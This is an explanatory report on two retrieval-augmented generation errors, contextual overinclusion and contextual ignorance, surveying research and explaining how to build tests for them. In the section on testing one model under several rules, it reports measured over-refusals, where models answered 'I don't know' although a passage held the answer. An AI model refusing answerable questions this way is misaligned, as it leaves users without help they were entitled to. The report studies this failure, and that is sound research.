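# Contextual overinclusion and contextual ignorance in retrieval-augmented language models

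## What the two errors are

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages of text and a language model answers a question with those passages in its input. The passages often don't contain the answer, and nothing marks the ones that do. The model can therefore base its answer on text that doesn't answer the question, an error called contextual overinclusion. It can also disregard a passage that does answer the question and reply from what it learned in training, which is called contextual ignorance. Both names come from *KnowPO*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in August 2024 and in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, in April 2025.

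### Retrieval, memory and passages that miss

A language model stores its knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so that knowledge stays fixed once training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that this knowledge can be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and that it doesn't include a client's files or yesterday's news. More training often doesn't solve the problem, because it requires access to the parameters and can damage the model's existing abilities. RAG leaves the parameters unchanged and adds retrieved text to the model's input.

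Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and their system is still a good example of the steps. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A neural network turned each chunk $z$ into a vector $d(z)$, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the vectors went into an index. A second network turned each question $x$ into a vector $q(x)$. The system scored chunks by the inner product of the two vectors, which is larger the better they line up, and passed the top few (five or ten during training) to the language model along with the question.

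"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" shows that the retrieved passages affect the answers. The experiment used the same model, without retraining, on 82 world leadership positions whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With an index from 2016, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with an index from 2018 it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% for one mismatch and 4% for the other.

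In many newer systems, the model chooses when and how often to search, which Tang and colleagues treat as agentic RAG. The problem stays the same, because the model still has to handle the passages it receives. All the passages supplied with one question make up the *context*.

A model's *memory answer* (papers usually say "parametric answer") is the reply it would give with no passages. It covers less than everything the model has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that fact and had it supply the rest or answer a question with that text as context. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% of them from differently worded questions unless they worked through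 intermediate steps first. So the memory answer can depend on whether the model reasons before answering.

Search systems return useless passages because they rank passages by their resemblance to the question and return the top few, however poor they are. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested vector-based retrievers on pairs of documents. For a question about who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the retrievers preferred a document that repeats the game's title and mentions its mixed reviews over one that names Ubisoft as the publisher in the middle of sentences about a Nigerian town. They favoured short documents, repeated names, exact word matches and material near the beginning. When a document without the answer combined several of these features, even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of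 the time. Fayyaz and colleagues designed the documents to fool the retrievers, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary searches fail.

A retriever also stores facts of its own, because it is built from a pretrained language model. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) compared how retrievers score two passages. One states the queried relation with an unexpected answer, and the other mentions the expected answer but states a different relation. In all eight retrievers they tested, the more strongly the underlying model expected an answer, the more the scores shifted towards the passage mentioning it, though the correlations were modest (0.13 to 0.30). When a fact has changed, which is when retrieval should help most, this bias can lead the search to favour passages with the old answer.

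### When a passage counts as relevant

Defining the two errors requires a stricter sense of "relevant" than common usage, which ranges from containing the answer to being roughly on the topic. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) defines a context as relevant if an answer to the question logically follows from it, whether or not that answer is true. For example, a passage stating that the Moon orbits Mars is relevant to the question of what the Moon orbits.

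A passage can be on the right topic and still fail this test. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write over 50,000 questions that look answerable from a given paragraph but are not. The result was SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset from which Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both later drew material. One paragraph, from an article on the Endangered Species Act, mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It can't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" because it never names the treaty, but the Bald Eagle Protection Act serves as a decoy. The crowdworkers had to make sure that every paragraph contained a decoy, and about half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions, from both people and computer systems, matched it exactly.

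Li and colleagues call an irrelevant context "hard" when it shares the question's topic, as the whale paragraph does, and "easy" when it doesn't. They also warn against judging a passage relevant just because it contains the answer's words. Many passages in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with retrieved documents, contain those words without implying the answer.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a close alternative. A context is *sufficient* if some plausible answer can be given from the information in it. As with relevance, a sufficient context may support a false answer. The two differ mainly because Joren and colleagues judge the whole context at once. Suppose Alice is Bob's mother according to one passage, and all her children were born in New York according to another. Together the passages establish where Bob was born, but a tester who labelled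 them one at a time would discard both as irrelevant, since neither is enough alone. Joren and colleagues are also stricter about ambiguity. They count "Ali lives in Paris" as insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. They also sampled questions from Musique, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. By their measure, 55.4% of the sampled questions had insufficient context, even though the benchmark comes with its own supporting snippets.

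### The definitions and the election example

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of combined passages by simplifying. They give the model four passages and allow at most one of them to yield an answer. Write $S$ for the set of answers that follow from the context, $\alpha$ for the memory answer and $y$ for the model's reply. The behaviour they want is then:

- if $S$ contains one answer $a$, the reply should be $y = a$, even where $a$ contradicts memory;
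- if $S$ is empty, the reply should be $y = \alpha$.

They use the term *conflicting context* only for a context whose answer differs from the memory answer. A context is irrelevant if $S$ is empty.

The paper defines contextual overinclusion as the case where the model "incorrectly uses irrelevant contextual information to construct answers". Contextual ignorance is the case where it "disregards the context entirely and relies exclusively on its parameter knowledge". In the paper's example, the model is asked who the Democratic candidate was in the 2024 US presidential election, and its answer from memory is Joe Biden.

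One context reports that Biden left the race on July 21 and that Kamala Harris became the presumed nominee. It also lists possible running mates, including Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. The other context covers only 1968, when President Lyndon Johnson withdrew and Hubert Humphrey became the Democratic nominee.

| | Context naming Harris | Context about 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted answer | Kamala Harris | Joe Biden |
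| Contextual overinclusion | Mark Kelly | Hubert Humphrey |
| Contextual ignorance | Joe Biden | (empty) |

In the Harris column, "Kamala Harris" is the wanted answer because it follows from the text, and the model has to abandon "Joe Biden" to reach it. "Mark Kelly" is overinclusion. The text mentions him in connection with the right party and the right election, but as a possible running mate. His name appears in the same passage as Harris's, so overinclusion can happen even with a relevant passage, which usually contains other material that the model can wrongly pick up. "Joe Biden" is ignorance, because the context held a usable answer and the model replied as though it had read nothing.

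In the 1968 column, no answer follows from the text. "Hubert Humphrey" is overinclusion again. It is a tempting error because he was a Democratic presidential nominee who stepped in after a president withdrew, but in the wrong year. "Joe Biden", which counted as an error earlier, is now the wanted answer.

That is why the last cell is empty. Zhang and colleagues call ignorance "a behavior deemed erroneous solely in conflicting contexts". (An earlier sentence of theirs seems to say that both errors can occur in both kinds of context, but the definition and the empty cell rule that out.) If the context contains nothing usable, a model that answers from memory hasn't ignored anything it should have used. A reader therefore needs to see the passages, as well as the question and the reply "Joe Biden", to tell whether the model made a mistake.

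They also need the rule the system is meant to follow. The expected answer in the 1968 column is false, because Biden was not the Democratic candidate on election day. It counts as right only because Zhang and colleagues want a model to use its memory when the passages don't help. Other researchers would rather have the model decline to answer.

Conflict also matters for the more practical reason that an answer can reveal contextual ignorance only when the model's memory and the context disagree. If the model's memory had already held Harris as the answer, it could have replied "Kamala Harris" whether or not it used the context.

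### The order of priority behind the errors

The rule that gives the table its wanted answers is older than the names of the errors. Li and colleagues had laid it down in 2022 as an order of priority among sources of information:

relevant context > the model's memory > irrelevant context

The 2022 work states this as a training target. Let $M$ be the original model, $M'$ the retrained one, $q$ the question and $c$ the context. If $c$ is relevant, $M'(c+q)$ should equal the answer that $c$ entails. If $c$ is irrelevant, $M'(c+q)$ should equal $M(q)$, the answer the original model gives from memory. Zhang and colleagues state the same two conditions with $S$ and $\alpha$. They cite the 2022 work and compare their training method with it.

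Each error reverses two items in the 2022 order. In contextual ignorance, the model relies on memory instead of relevant context. When it answers "Hubert Humphrey", it relies on irrelevant context instead of memory. "Mark Kelly" is an odder case, because the model relies on the useless part of the context instead of the useful part, and memory may not be involved. The 2022 order ranks whole contexts, so it doesn't separately cover a distracting name inside a relevant passage. Zhang and colleagues filled that gap by making "Mark Kelly" an example of overinclusion.

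*Controllability*, one of two properties Li and colleagues wanted in a model, is its tendency to follow a relevant context that contradicts its memory. Zhang and colleagues call this adherence and measure it as $R_{Ad}$, the share of conflicting contexts on which the model gives the context's answer. Li and colleagues illustrate a failure with a biography of Roger Waters altered to make him a member of the Rolling Stones. When they asked which band Waters and Dave Gilmour had been in, an ordinary T5 model (an older Google language model) answered "Pink Floyd". The answer is true, but it is contextual ignorance in *KnowPO*'s terms because the model did not follow the context.

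*Robustness* corresponds to noise robustness, the capacity to withstand irrelevant passages, though the two papers measure it slightly differently. For Li and colleagues, a model succeeds if it doesn't take its answer from an irrelevant passage. Zhang and colleagues also require the reply to agree with the memory answer, and $R_{Ro}$ is the share of irrelevant contexts on which it does. A model that responded to the 1968 context with a name found neither in that context nor in its memory could pass Li and colleagues' 2022 test but would fail Zhang and colleagues' later one. Li and colleagues show a clear case of overinclusion, in which the same T5 model was asked how British art has survived in Normandy and given a passage about how Norman art has survived in Britain. It answered with stonework and metalwork.

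### Invention and false passages

If the model had named Bernie Sanders in the election example, it would have invented the answer rather than taken it from the context or from memory. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) partly separates such cases. It breaks a response into single claims and checks each incorrect claim against the passages. An incorrect claim may follow from a passage that also supports part of the true answer, which is roughly where "Mark Kelly" belongs, or from a passage that supports none of it, as with "Hubert Humphrey". RAGChecker classifies incorrect claims that follow from no passage as hallucination.

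That last category is too broad for this report. Given the Harris context, "Joe Biden" and "Bernie Sanders" would both fall into it because both are wrong and neither follows from the passages, but the first is contextual ignorance and the second is invention. To tell them apart, a tester has to know what the model answers without any passages, which *RAGChecker* does not require. *RAGChecker* does treat memory as a source of correct claims, labelling those that follow from no passage "self-knowledge".

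A model that repeats a false answer from a relevant passage commits neither error. Li and colleagues, for example, took a text on the end of the Warsaw Pact and changed the country where officials met to dissolve the alliance from Hungary to Russia. The altered text is relevant because it entails "Russia", so a model that gives this answer is not making either mistake. Zhang and colleagues state that a conflicting answer need not be true. In their scheme, the answer from memory and the answer from the context can both be wrong, provided they differ.

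The user may want the true answer rather than the one in the passage. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) separates following the context (faithfulness) from being right about the world (factuality), and the user's instruction determines which applies. Models received the same questions and passages under two instructions, one to answer strictly from the context and one to treat it as possibly misleading and put the facts first. "Russia" would be the correct answer to the Warsaw Pact question under the first instruction but a mistake under the second, where a model that answered "Hungary" from memory would be doing what the user asked. *KnowPO* has no such second instruction and classifies "Hungary" as contextual ignorance.

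## Decide how the model should answer when no passage helps

When a search brings back nothing useful, the model can answer from memory or decline to answer. A tester has to decide which counts as right before running any questions, because a model that follows one policy will be marked wrong under the other. Zhang and colleagues chose answering from memory. Several companies that sell language models publish ready-made instructions for declining.

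### One question under three rules

Under the *fallback rule*, the model answers from the context if the context contains the answer, and otherwise from memory. Under the *context-only rule*, the model answers from the context if it can and otherwise abstains (declines to answer). Under a *memory-first rule*, the model answers from memory when it is certain and consults the passages only when it isn't.

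Take the election question again, with the 1968 passage, and suppose the model is certain of its memory answer, "Joe Biden".

| Reply | Fallback | Context-only | Memory-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Joe Biden" | right | wrong | right |
| "I don't know" | wrong | right | wrong |
| "Hubert Humphrey" | wrong | wrong | wrong |

"Hubert Humphrey" is the only reply that is wrong under every rule, so a tester can count contextual overinclusion before picking a rule. The other two replies can't be scored until the tester picks one. Under the context-only rule, "Joe Biden" is also wrong, but it is neither contextual overinclusion nor contextual ignorance, so a context-only test needs another label for it, such as "unsupported answer".

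The fallback and memory-first columns match here but differ for the passage naming Harris. With that passage, the fallback rule requires "Kamala Harris", while the memory-first rule still requires "Joe Biden", which Zhang and colleagues list as contextual ignorance. A test with only irrelevant passages therefore can't show which of these two rules a model is following.

### Falling back on memory

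Models learn a great deal in training, and that knowledge is no less reliable when a search fails. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) use a sample prompt to ask which organ a pacemaker is associated with. The supplied pages include one on a Lutheran church in Strasbourg, one on organ replacement in animals and one on a disease that can develop after a pacemaker is implanted. The last contains the answer. If the search had missed it and no other page had helped, a model restricted to the passages would have had to decline, although any recent model could correctly answer "the heart" without them.

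How much the fallback rule saves depends on the questions. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, sorted questions from three public datasets by whether the model knew the answer and whether the passages held it. They put each question to the model several times without passages, and counted the answer as known if the share of correct replies passed a set threshold. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then judged whether the three retrieved Wikipedia passages contained or implied the answer. Their counts for LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model, give these shares:

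| Dataset | Questions with no answer in the passages | Of these, known to the model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4,630 | 1,978 (43%) |
| WebQuestions | 948 | 105 (11%) |
| Natural Questions | 1,277 | 105 (8%) |

On the trivia questions, a context-only rule would discard correct answers to more than two in every five questions. On Natural Questions it would discard a correct answer to about one question in twelve, while the fallback rule would have the model answer the other eleven as well, mostly wrongly. LLaMA-2-13B dates from 2023 and newer models store more facts, so the balance has probably shifted towards answering from memory. The count is easy to repeat on the questions a system will actually receive, and it is a better guide to the choice than a general preference for caution or helpfulness.

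Joren and colleagues found something similar with stronger models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Memory alone doesn't explain all of this, because correct answers remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer without passages. An insufficient passage can supply part of what the model needs, and memory can supply the rest. The strict form of the fallback rule accepts only the answer from memory, so it would count a correct answer as a mistake if the model reached it with a hint from the text.

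The usual objection to the fallback rule is that a model's memory goes out of date. In the election example, the rule rewards the outdated answer "Joe Biden" just when the search has failed to correct it. The rule is defensible for testing whether irrelevant text changes a model's answer, because the tester needs to know what the model would have answered without the text, even if that answer is wrong. It is much harder to defend as a policy for a product, whose users want correct information about the election.

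A fallback answer can also mislead users, who may well assume that it came from the documents the system searched. One remedy is to have the model state where the answer came from, as the rewritten training answers in *KnowPO* do. Given the 1968 passage, the model is meant to open with "Supplemental knowledge does not answer this question" and then give "Joe Biden" as an answer based on its own knowledge.

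That helps only if the statement is true, and the model writing it may have misread the passages. *KnowPO* gives examples of bad answers. In the one for contextual ignorance, the model has the passage naming Harris but still begins its reply by denying that the supplemental knowledge answers the question. In the one for overinclusion, the model attributes "Hubert Humphrey" to both supplemental knowledge and its "own understanding". The correct answer, "Kamala Harris", carries the same mixed attribution, so a user couldn't tell from the wording which answer to trust. Zhang and colleagues introduced the format mainly to even out the lengths of good and bad training answers, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished design for users. A tester who relies on such statements should score them separately from the answers.

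### Staying within the passages

A reader can check an answer that comes only from the passages. Wang and colleagues' prompt requires the model to name the page on which it found the answer or, if it finds none, to write "None" as the source and "Answer not found in the given context" as the answer. Anthropic's developer guide *Reduce hallucinations* also suggests restricting the model to the supplied documents. It recommends having the model look for a direct quotation to support each claim and delete any claim that has none.

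A system can also use abstention to decide when to read more passages. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro read retrieved Wikipedia pages in batches, starting with the best matches. If a batch contained the answer, the model gave it and stopped. If not, the model was supposed to say so and go on to the next batch. If it had answered from memory at the first unhelpful batch, it would never have reached the later pages. On Natural Questions, the model got 57.8% of answers exactly right while reading an average of 76.8 pages per question, compared with 57.2% when it read 100 pages at once.

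A model that refuses when no passage helps discards knowledge it could have used, a loss that Sun and colleagues counted. Whether refusing is worth that loss depends on the harm a wrong answer could do. Sun and colleagues name medicine, law and finance as fields where a made-up answer is a serious risk, and there a refusal that sends someone to look elsewhere may be the less harmful mistake. A system that can search repeatedly may not have to show the user a refusal. The sample instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* allow another search when the top results don't answer the core question.

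A model may not obey the rule, though. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro batches that lacked the relevant page and told it to report that the answer was not there, but it answered anyway 54.3% of the time. Adding two, four, six or eight worked examples to the prompt, split equally between answerable and unanswerable cases, brought no significant improvement. When they reversed the reading order so that the worst matches came first, the model had to get through an average of 3.8 unhelpful batches before a useful one, instead of fewer than 0.5. Its final accuracy fell considerably, since a single false answer along the way ends the search.

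Wang and colleagues accept only "answer not found" for these batches, so the 54.3% probably includes some correct answers from memory, which a fallback rule would have allowed. Some batches may also have contained the answer on a page that nobody had marked as relevant, since Wikipedia often repeats a fact in several articles. They conclude that prompting alone won't teach a model to admit ignorance, and that training has to penalise unsupported answers and reward correct abstentions. That conclusion rests on one model and one style of prompt, and they acknowledge that newer models, such as the Gemini 3 family, are better. Their results do show that telling a model to "answer only from the passages" doesn't guarantee that it will.

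### Putting memory first

The memory-first rule suits a system whose retrieved passages are less reliable than its model's memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, mention tutoring, which may rely more on the model's own knowledge, and the need to resist misinformation in retrieved text. For example, a model shouldn't discard correct chemistry from its training because a search returned a mistaken forum post.

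However, the memory-first rule blocks the updates that retrieval is meant to supply. It would do worst on facts that change, such as the world leaders in Lewis and colleagues' experiment. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem by having the model use its memory only when it is certain. This does little to catch outdated facts, because a model can be entirely sure of something that was true when its training ended but has since changed. The rule is easier to justify for subjects that rarely change, such as school mathematics, than for questions about the news.

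Wu and colleagues' memory-first instruction is also incomplete. It directs an unsure model to the relevant passages but doesn't cover what the model should do if there are none.

### Abstaining only when memory fails too

Sun and colleagues address this gap with what can be called the *mixed rule*. The model uses the context if it answers the question, answers from memory if only memory has the answer, and abstains if neither does. They argue that using only the passages to decide which questions the model should answer wrongly excludes questions like the 1,978 from TriviaQA, while using only its memory excludes everything it can learn only from the passages. Joren and colleagues propose nearly the same ideal, in which the model answers correctly if the context and its knowledge together suffice, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. The rule is still used as a training target.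 *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions into the same four groups and sets the same target responses.

Sun and colleagues also have evidence against the plain fallback rule. They tested RAAT and Ret-Robust, two models that other researchers had trained to keep answering despite irrelevant passages. Neither model abstained on any test question, even those it could not answer correctly from either its memory or the passages.

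When neither source has the answer, both teams train the model to prefer "I don't know" over the true answer as well as over false ones. Sun and colleagues argue that rewarding a correct answer without support may encourage speculation. That makes sense for training, because a model rewarded for lucky guesses will guess more. It is less clearly right for scoring. A model that gives the correct answer in four tries out of ten falls below a threshold of one half, but it isn't exactly guessing, and the user who receives the correct answer is better off. A tester can give such replies no credit, but should record how many there were.

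The hard part of the mixed rule is deciding whether the model can answer correctly on its own. Sun and colleagues check its answers against an answer key. By that standard, a model that always names Biden gets the candidate wrong, so it should reply "I don't know" to the 1968 passage. A deployed model has no answer key and can use only its own confidence, so prompts make that the test. A sample instruction in OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* permits some outside knowledge if the model is "confident in the answer", and *KnowPO*'s training prompt instructs the model to reply "I don't know" if unsure.

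That line in the training prompt brings *KnowPO* close to the mixed rule in practice. Zhang and colleagues also let the model say "I don't know" when they collected the memory answers, so that may be the memory answer for some questions. They differ from Sun and colleagues over how to treat confident mistakes. On the 1968 passage, a model that is sure the answer is Biden is right by the confidence standard and wrong by the answer key. Anyone who adopts the mixed rule has to say which standard applies. The answer key is better for judging a product. The confidence standard is fairer for testing whether irrelevant passages disturb a model, since a passage about 1968 could not have told it about Harris.

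### Testing one model under several rules

A single system may need more than one of these rules, because its users want different things. Wu and colleagues tested whether models can switch. They wrote three instructions, which they call Context-Exclusive, Context-First and Memory-First, and which correspond to the context-only, fallback and memory-first rules. They then combined each instruction with three kinds of context. Only the instruction and the passages changed from one condition to another, while the question stayed the same. The wanted replies were:

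| Instruction | Context agrees with memory | Context conflicts with memory | Context is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-Exclusive | shared answer | context's answer | "I don't know" |
| Context-First | shared answer | context's answer | memory answer |
| Memory-First | shared answer | memory answer | memory answer |

The questions came from three datasets. Two of them, HotpotQA and DisentQA, already existed, and Wu and colleagues used versions with added conflicting passages. They built the third, URAQ, with GPT-4o-mini, which generated simple facts, such as that a hummingbird can hover in mid-air, and an altered version of each. It then generated questions that take several steps of reasoning and whose answers depend on which version one accepts. Wu and colleagues kept only the four-step questions whose underlying facts all the tested models had learned. In the agreeing and conflicting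 conditions, they placed one relevant passage at a random position among irrelevant ones, with up to 1,000 passages in total for URAQ, 64 for DisentQA and 32 for HotpotQA. The tested models were Meta's Llama-3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 and 72 billion.

Wu and colleagues scored the results at three levels. The most lenient scores each cell of the table separately. A stricter one requires a model to get a question right in all three contexts under one instruction. The strictest requires all nine cells, and no model scored above 50% on it on any dataset. Llama-3.1-8B came close to 0% at times, and Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the four, scored up to 44.4% lower on URAQ than on the other datasets. Requiring all nine cells makes these results look worse than they are, since a model that got each cell right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass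 on only 39% of questions. The strict score is still useful because it gives no credit to a model that always relies on its memory or always relies on the passages.

Even when the passages were good and agreed with the model's memory, the Context-Exclusive instruction lowered accuracy compared with the other two instructions, by up to 12.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and up to 4.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Wu and colleagues drew samples of 100 questions that a model had got wrong under this instruction but right under the others. Depending on the model and dataset, between 52% and 98% of these errors were over-refusals, meaning that the model answered "I don't know" to a question it could have answered correctly, even though a passage contained the answer.

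With conflicting passages, the Context-Exclusive instruction raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by nearly 20% but lowered Llama-3.1's by up to 10.2%. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Llama depends more on context. This is puzzling, because a model that depends more on context should do well when told to use only the context.

When given only a few irrelevant passages, models under the two instructions that allow memory often replied "no", "none" or "0" to questions whose answers they knew. Asked whether plants make their food by photosynthesis or "moonthesis", the model answered "No" with a single passage, but with 1,000 it explained that the word was photosynthesis and answered correctly. Wu and colleagues looked at 100 questions that a model had got wrong with one passage and right with 1,000. For Qwen2.5-72B, 84% followed this pattern under Context-First and 77% under Memory-First.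 For Llama-3.1-70B, the shares were 56% and 65%.

They attribute this to a kind of laziness, where a model with too much to read stops looking for the right passage and answers from memory. The prompt may be as much the cause, because it demanded a bare number, a yes or no, or a name, and under these two instructions it gave the model no way to report that the passages were useless. "None" may have been the closest to an abstention that the format allowed. In the photosynthesis example, the long, correct reply also dropped the required format, which is consistent with the model doing better once it stopped following that part of the prompt.

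Llama's accuracy dropped by up to 60.1% as the number of passages grew under the Context-Exclusive instruction, which called for "I don't know" when the passages were irrelevant. Qwen's accuracy barely changed. For this comparison, Wu and colleagues counted a question only if the model also answered it correctly when the context agreed with its memory. Some of Llama's decline could therefore come from failing to find a good passage in a long context, rather than from failing to abstain. All four models date from 2024, so the figures don't show how current models behave. The nine-cell design can still be used with any model, and it detects failures that a test with one instruction would miss.

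### Writing the rule into the prompt and the scoring key

The prompt and the scoring key have to express the same rule, so it is best to write them together.

1. Write down the wanted reply for each case: a context that agrees with memory, one that conflicts with it, an irrelevant one where the model knows the answer, and an irrelevant one where it doesn't. Under the mixed rule, add whether "knows" means correct or confident. A case without a wanted reply, like the one in Wu and colleagues' memory-first instruction, will turn up as noise in the results.

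2. Put the behaviour for a missing answer into the prompt, with a fixed sentence for abstaining if the rule allows it. OpenAI's wording for GPT-4.1 is "I don't have the information needed to answer that", to be used even if the user insists on an answer. A fixed sentence is also easy to recognise when scoring. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to define what needs support and how much evidence is enough, and warns that missing evidence shouldn't automatically become a factual "no". Wu and colleagues' models made that mistake about photosynthesis.

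3. Forbid outside knowledge without forbidding inference. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* includes a warning that a blanket "do not infer" can stop the model from doing arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document. The strict sample prompt in the same guide nevertheless bans inference altogether. A model that obeyed it would have to refuse the question about Bob's birthplace, which takes two passages to answer.

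4. Try more than one position for the rule. For GPT-4.1 with long contexts, OpenAI recommends placing the instructions both before and after the passages, or before them if they appear only once. For Gemini 3, Google recommends putting the most important restrictions on the last line.

5. Copy the wanted replies into the scoring key, one for each pairing of question and context, and decide in advance how to treat a true answer that nothing in the passages supports. If the rule changes later, run the test again with a new prompt. Scoring the old replies with a new key would penalise the model for following the instructions it had.

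## Prepare the memory answers and the irrelevant passages

To test for the two errors, a tester needs a record of the model's answers without passages (its memory answers) and a set of passages known to contain no answer. The tester collects the memory answers first, because they are needed to tell whether a passage conflicts with the model's memory.

### Ask without passages

Zhang and colleagues collected memory answers with a short prompt containing the topic, the question and a request for a direct answer "without analysis", or "I don't know" if the model was unsure. Li and colleagues put worked examples before the question and wrote a different set for each model. Some examples were questions the model reliably got right. Others were questions it usually got wrong, with "I don't know" or a question mark as the answer, to encourage the model to abstain when it didn't know a fact.

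The memory prompt should differ from the later prompt only in having no passages. Zhang and colleagues' memory prompt names the topic, but the prompt they use to train the model with passages doesn't. Many SQuAD questions make little sense without a topic ("What was the name of the 1937 treaty?"), so an answer could change because the topic is missing. The model should also reason in both runs or in neither, because reasoning in only one may change its answer whatever the passages contain.

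Some replies will be "I don't know", and many others will be false. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, discarded the abstentions but kept the false answers, since those are stored in the model too. On PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, GPT-4 gave a wrong memory answer 48.7% of the time and abstained on only 0.5% of questions. Dropping the wrong answers would have removed nearly half the questions. Abstentions are better kept separate, because a model that says "I don't know" with and without irrelevant passages hasn't shown that it can keep its answer when they are added.

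### Ask more than once

A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, attribute this to the worked examples in the prompt and to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next word (greedy decoding), which removes the randomness but not the influence of the examples.

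Their method, SliCK, sorts questions by how reliably the model gets them right. As *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) describes it, the tester writes ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen worked examples, and collects greedy answers as well as 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5. The categories are:

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result |
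| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | some correct |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct |

A single greedy answer isn't enough to tell these categories apart. If it is correct, the question could be HighlyKnown, or it could be MaybeKnown and have happened to get a favourable prompt. If it is wrong, the model may lack the fact or may sometimes produce it when sampled.

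Unstable answers distort the noise robustness rate $R_{Ro}$, which counts only replies that match the memory answer. Suppose a model repeats its memory answer to certain questions in 80% of runs without passages. Even if irrelevant passages had no effect, $R_{Ro}$ on those questions would be 80%, and the tester would wrongly blame the passages for the 20% of replies that differ. Running the questions again without passages shows how often the answers change even when no passages are present.

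Sampling details vary. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) still uses SliCK, with 20 runs per question and three random examples in each run. *When to Trust Context* (2025) draws 32 samples and classes a question as "highly known" if at least 85% of them are correct and "weakly known" if some are correct but fewer than 30%.

### Sort by stability, and record correctness separately

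SliCK measures whether answers are correct, but a test of the two errors requires stable answers. If a model named Joe Biden as the 2024 Democratic candidate in every run, SliCK would class the question as Unknown, along with questions on which the model guesses a new name each time. Zhang and colleagues' test can still use the election question, because the memory answer is always the same. *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) extends SliCK with a category called "Confidently Unknown" for answers that are consistent but wrong.

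*When to Trust Context* describes a measure of answer stability that needs no answer key. The tester records the greedy answer, draws further samples and calculates the share that match it. The measure was meant for models such as Anthropic's Claude, whose developers don't release the probabilities of individual words. Equivalent answers such as "Biden" and "Joe Biden" have to count as a match, or the model will look less stable than it is.

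Repeating a prompt in the same wording may still overstate how stable a model's answer is. *Task Matters* (2025) accepts a memory answer only if the model gives it under every paraphrase of the prompt and also rejects the contrary answer. The second condition is partly meant to counter models' tendency to agree with whatever a prompt suggests, but it doesn't fully remove that problem. The paper treats the answers that meet both conditions as a lower bound on the model's beliefs.

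As a different check, Xie and colleagues asked each model for an answer with supporting background, then showed it that background as a passage and asked the question again. On PopQA, the share of answers that changed ranged from 2.3% (Llama2-70B) to 16.6% (Vicuna-33B), even though the passage supported the original answer according to an automatic check. They removed the questions whose answers changed.

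Filtering like this leaves each model with its own test set. It left 9,544 PopQA questions for GPT-4 and only 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, so a difference between their scores could come from the questions. Comparing models on the questions they share avoids this problem but favours well-known facts. Li and colleagues similarly tested controllability using only questions that all five of their pretrained models answered correctly from memory.

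A test that keeps only the most stable questions will also tend to show more contextual ignorance than a mixed one. On RGB, a dataset for testing RAG, Zhang and colleagues found that the more probable a memory answer was when the model had no passages, the less often the untrained model gave it up for a conflicting answer in the context. Keeping several bands of stability and reporting the error rates for each is safer.

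A fact's popularity is a poor measure of its stability. For example, many documents name the current prime minister, but older documents name earlier ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) therefore distinguishes how often a fact appeared in a model's training data from whether the fact has one settled answer. It estimates the first from Wikipedia page views and the second from how rarely the fact's entry changes in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

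### Build the conflicting and irrelevant contexts

With the memory answers recorded, the tester can assemble the passages. Zhang and colleagues drew theirs from SQuAD 2.0 and gave the model four at a time, in shuffled order:

| | Conflicting context | Irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that answer the question | 1 | 0 |
| Hard irrelevant passages (same topic) | 1 | 2 |
| Easy irrelevant passages (other topics) | 2 | 2 |

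The evaluation set built this way has 2,737 conflicting contexts and 1,908 irrelevant ones. Since the irrelevant contexts include an extra hard passage, the two kinds differ in more than whether they contain an answer.

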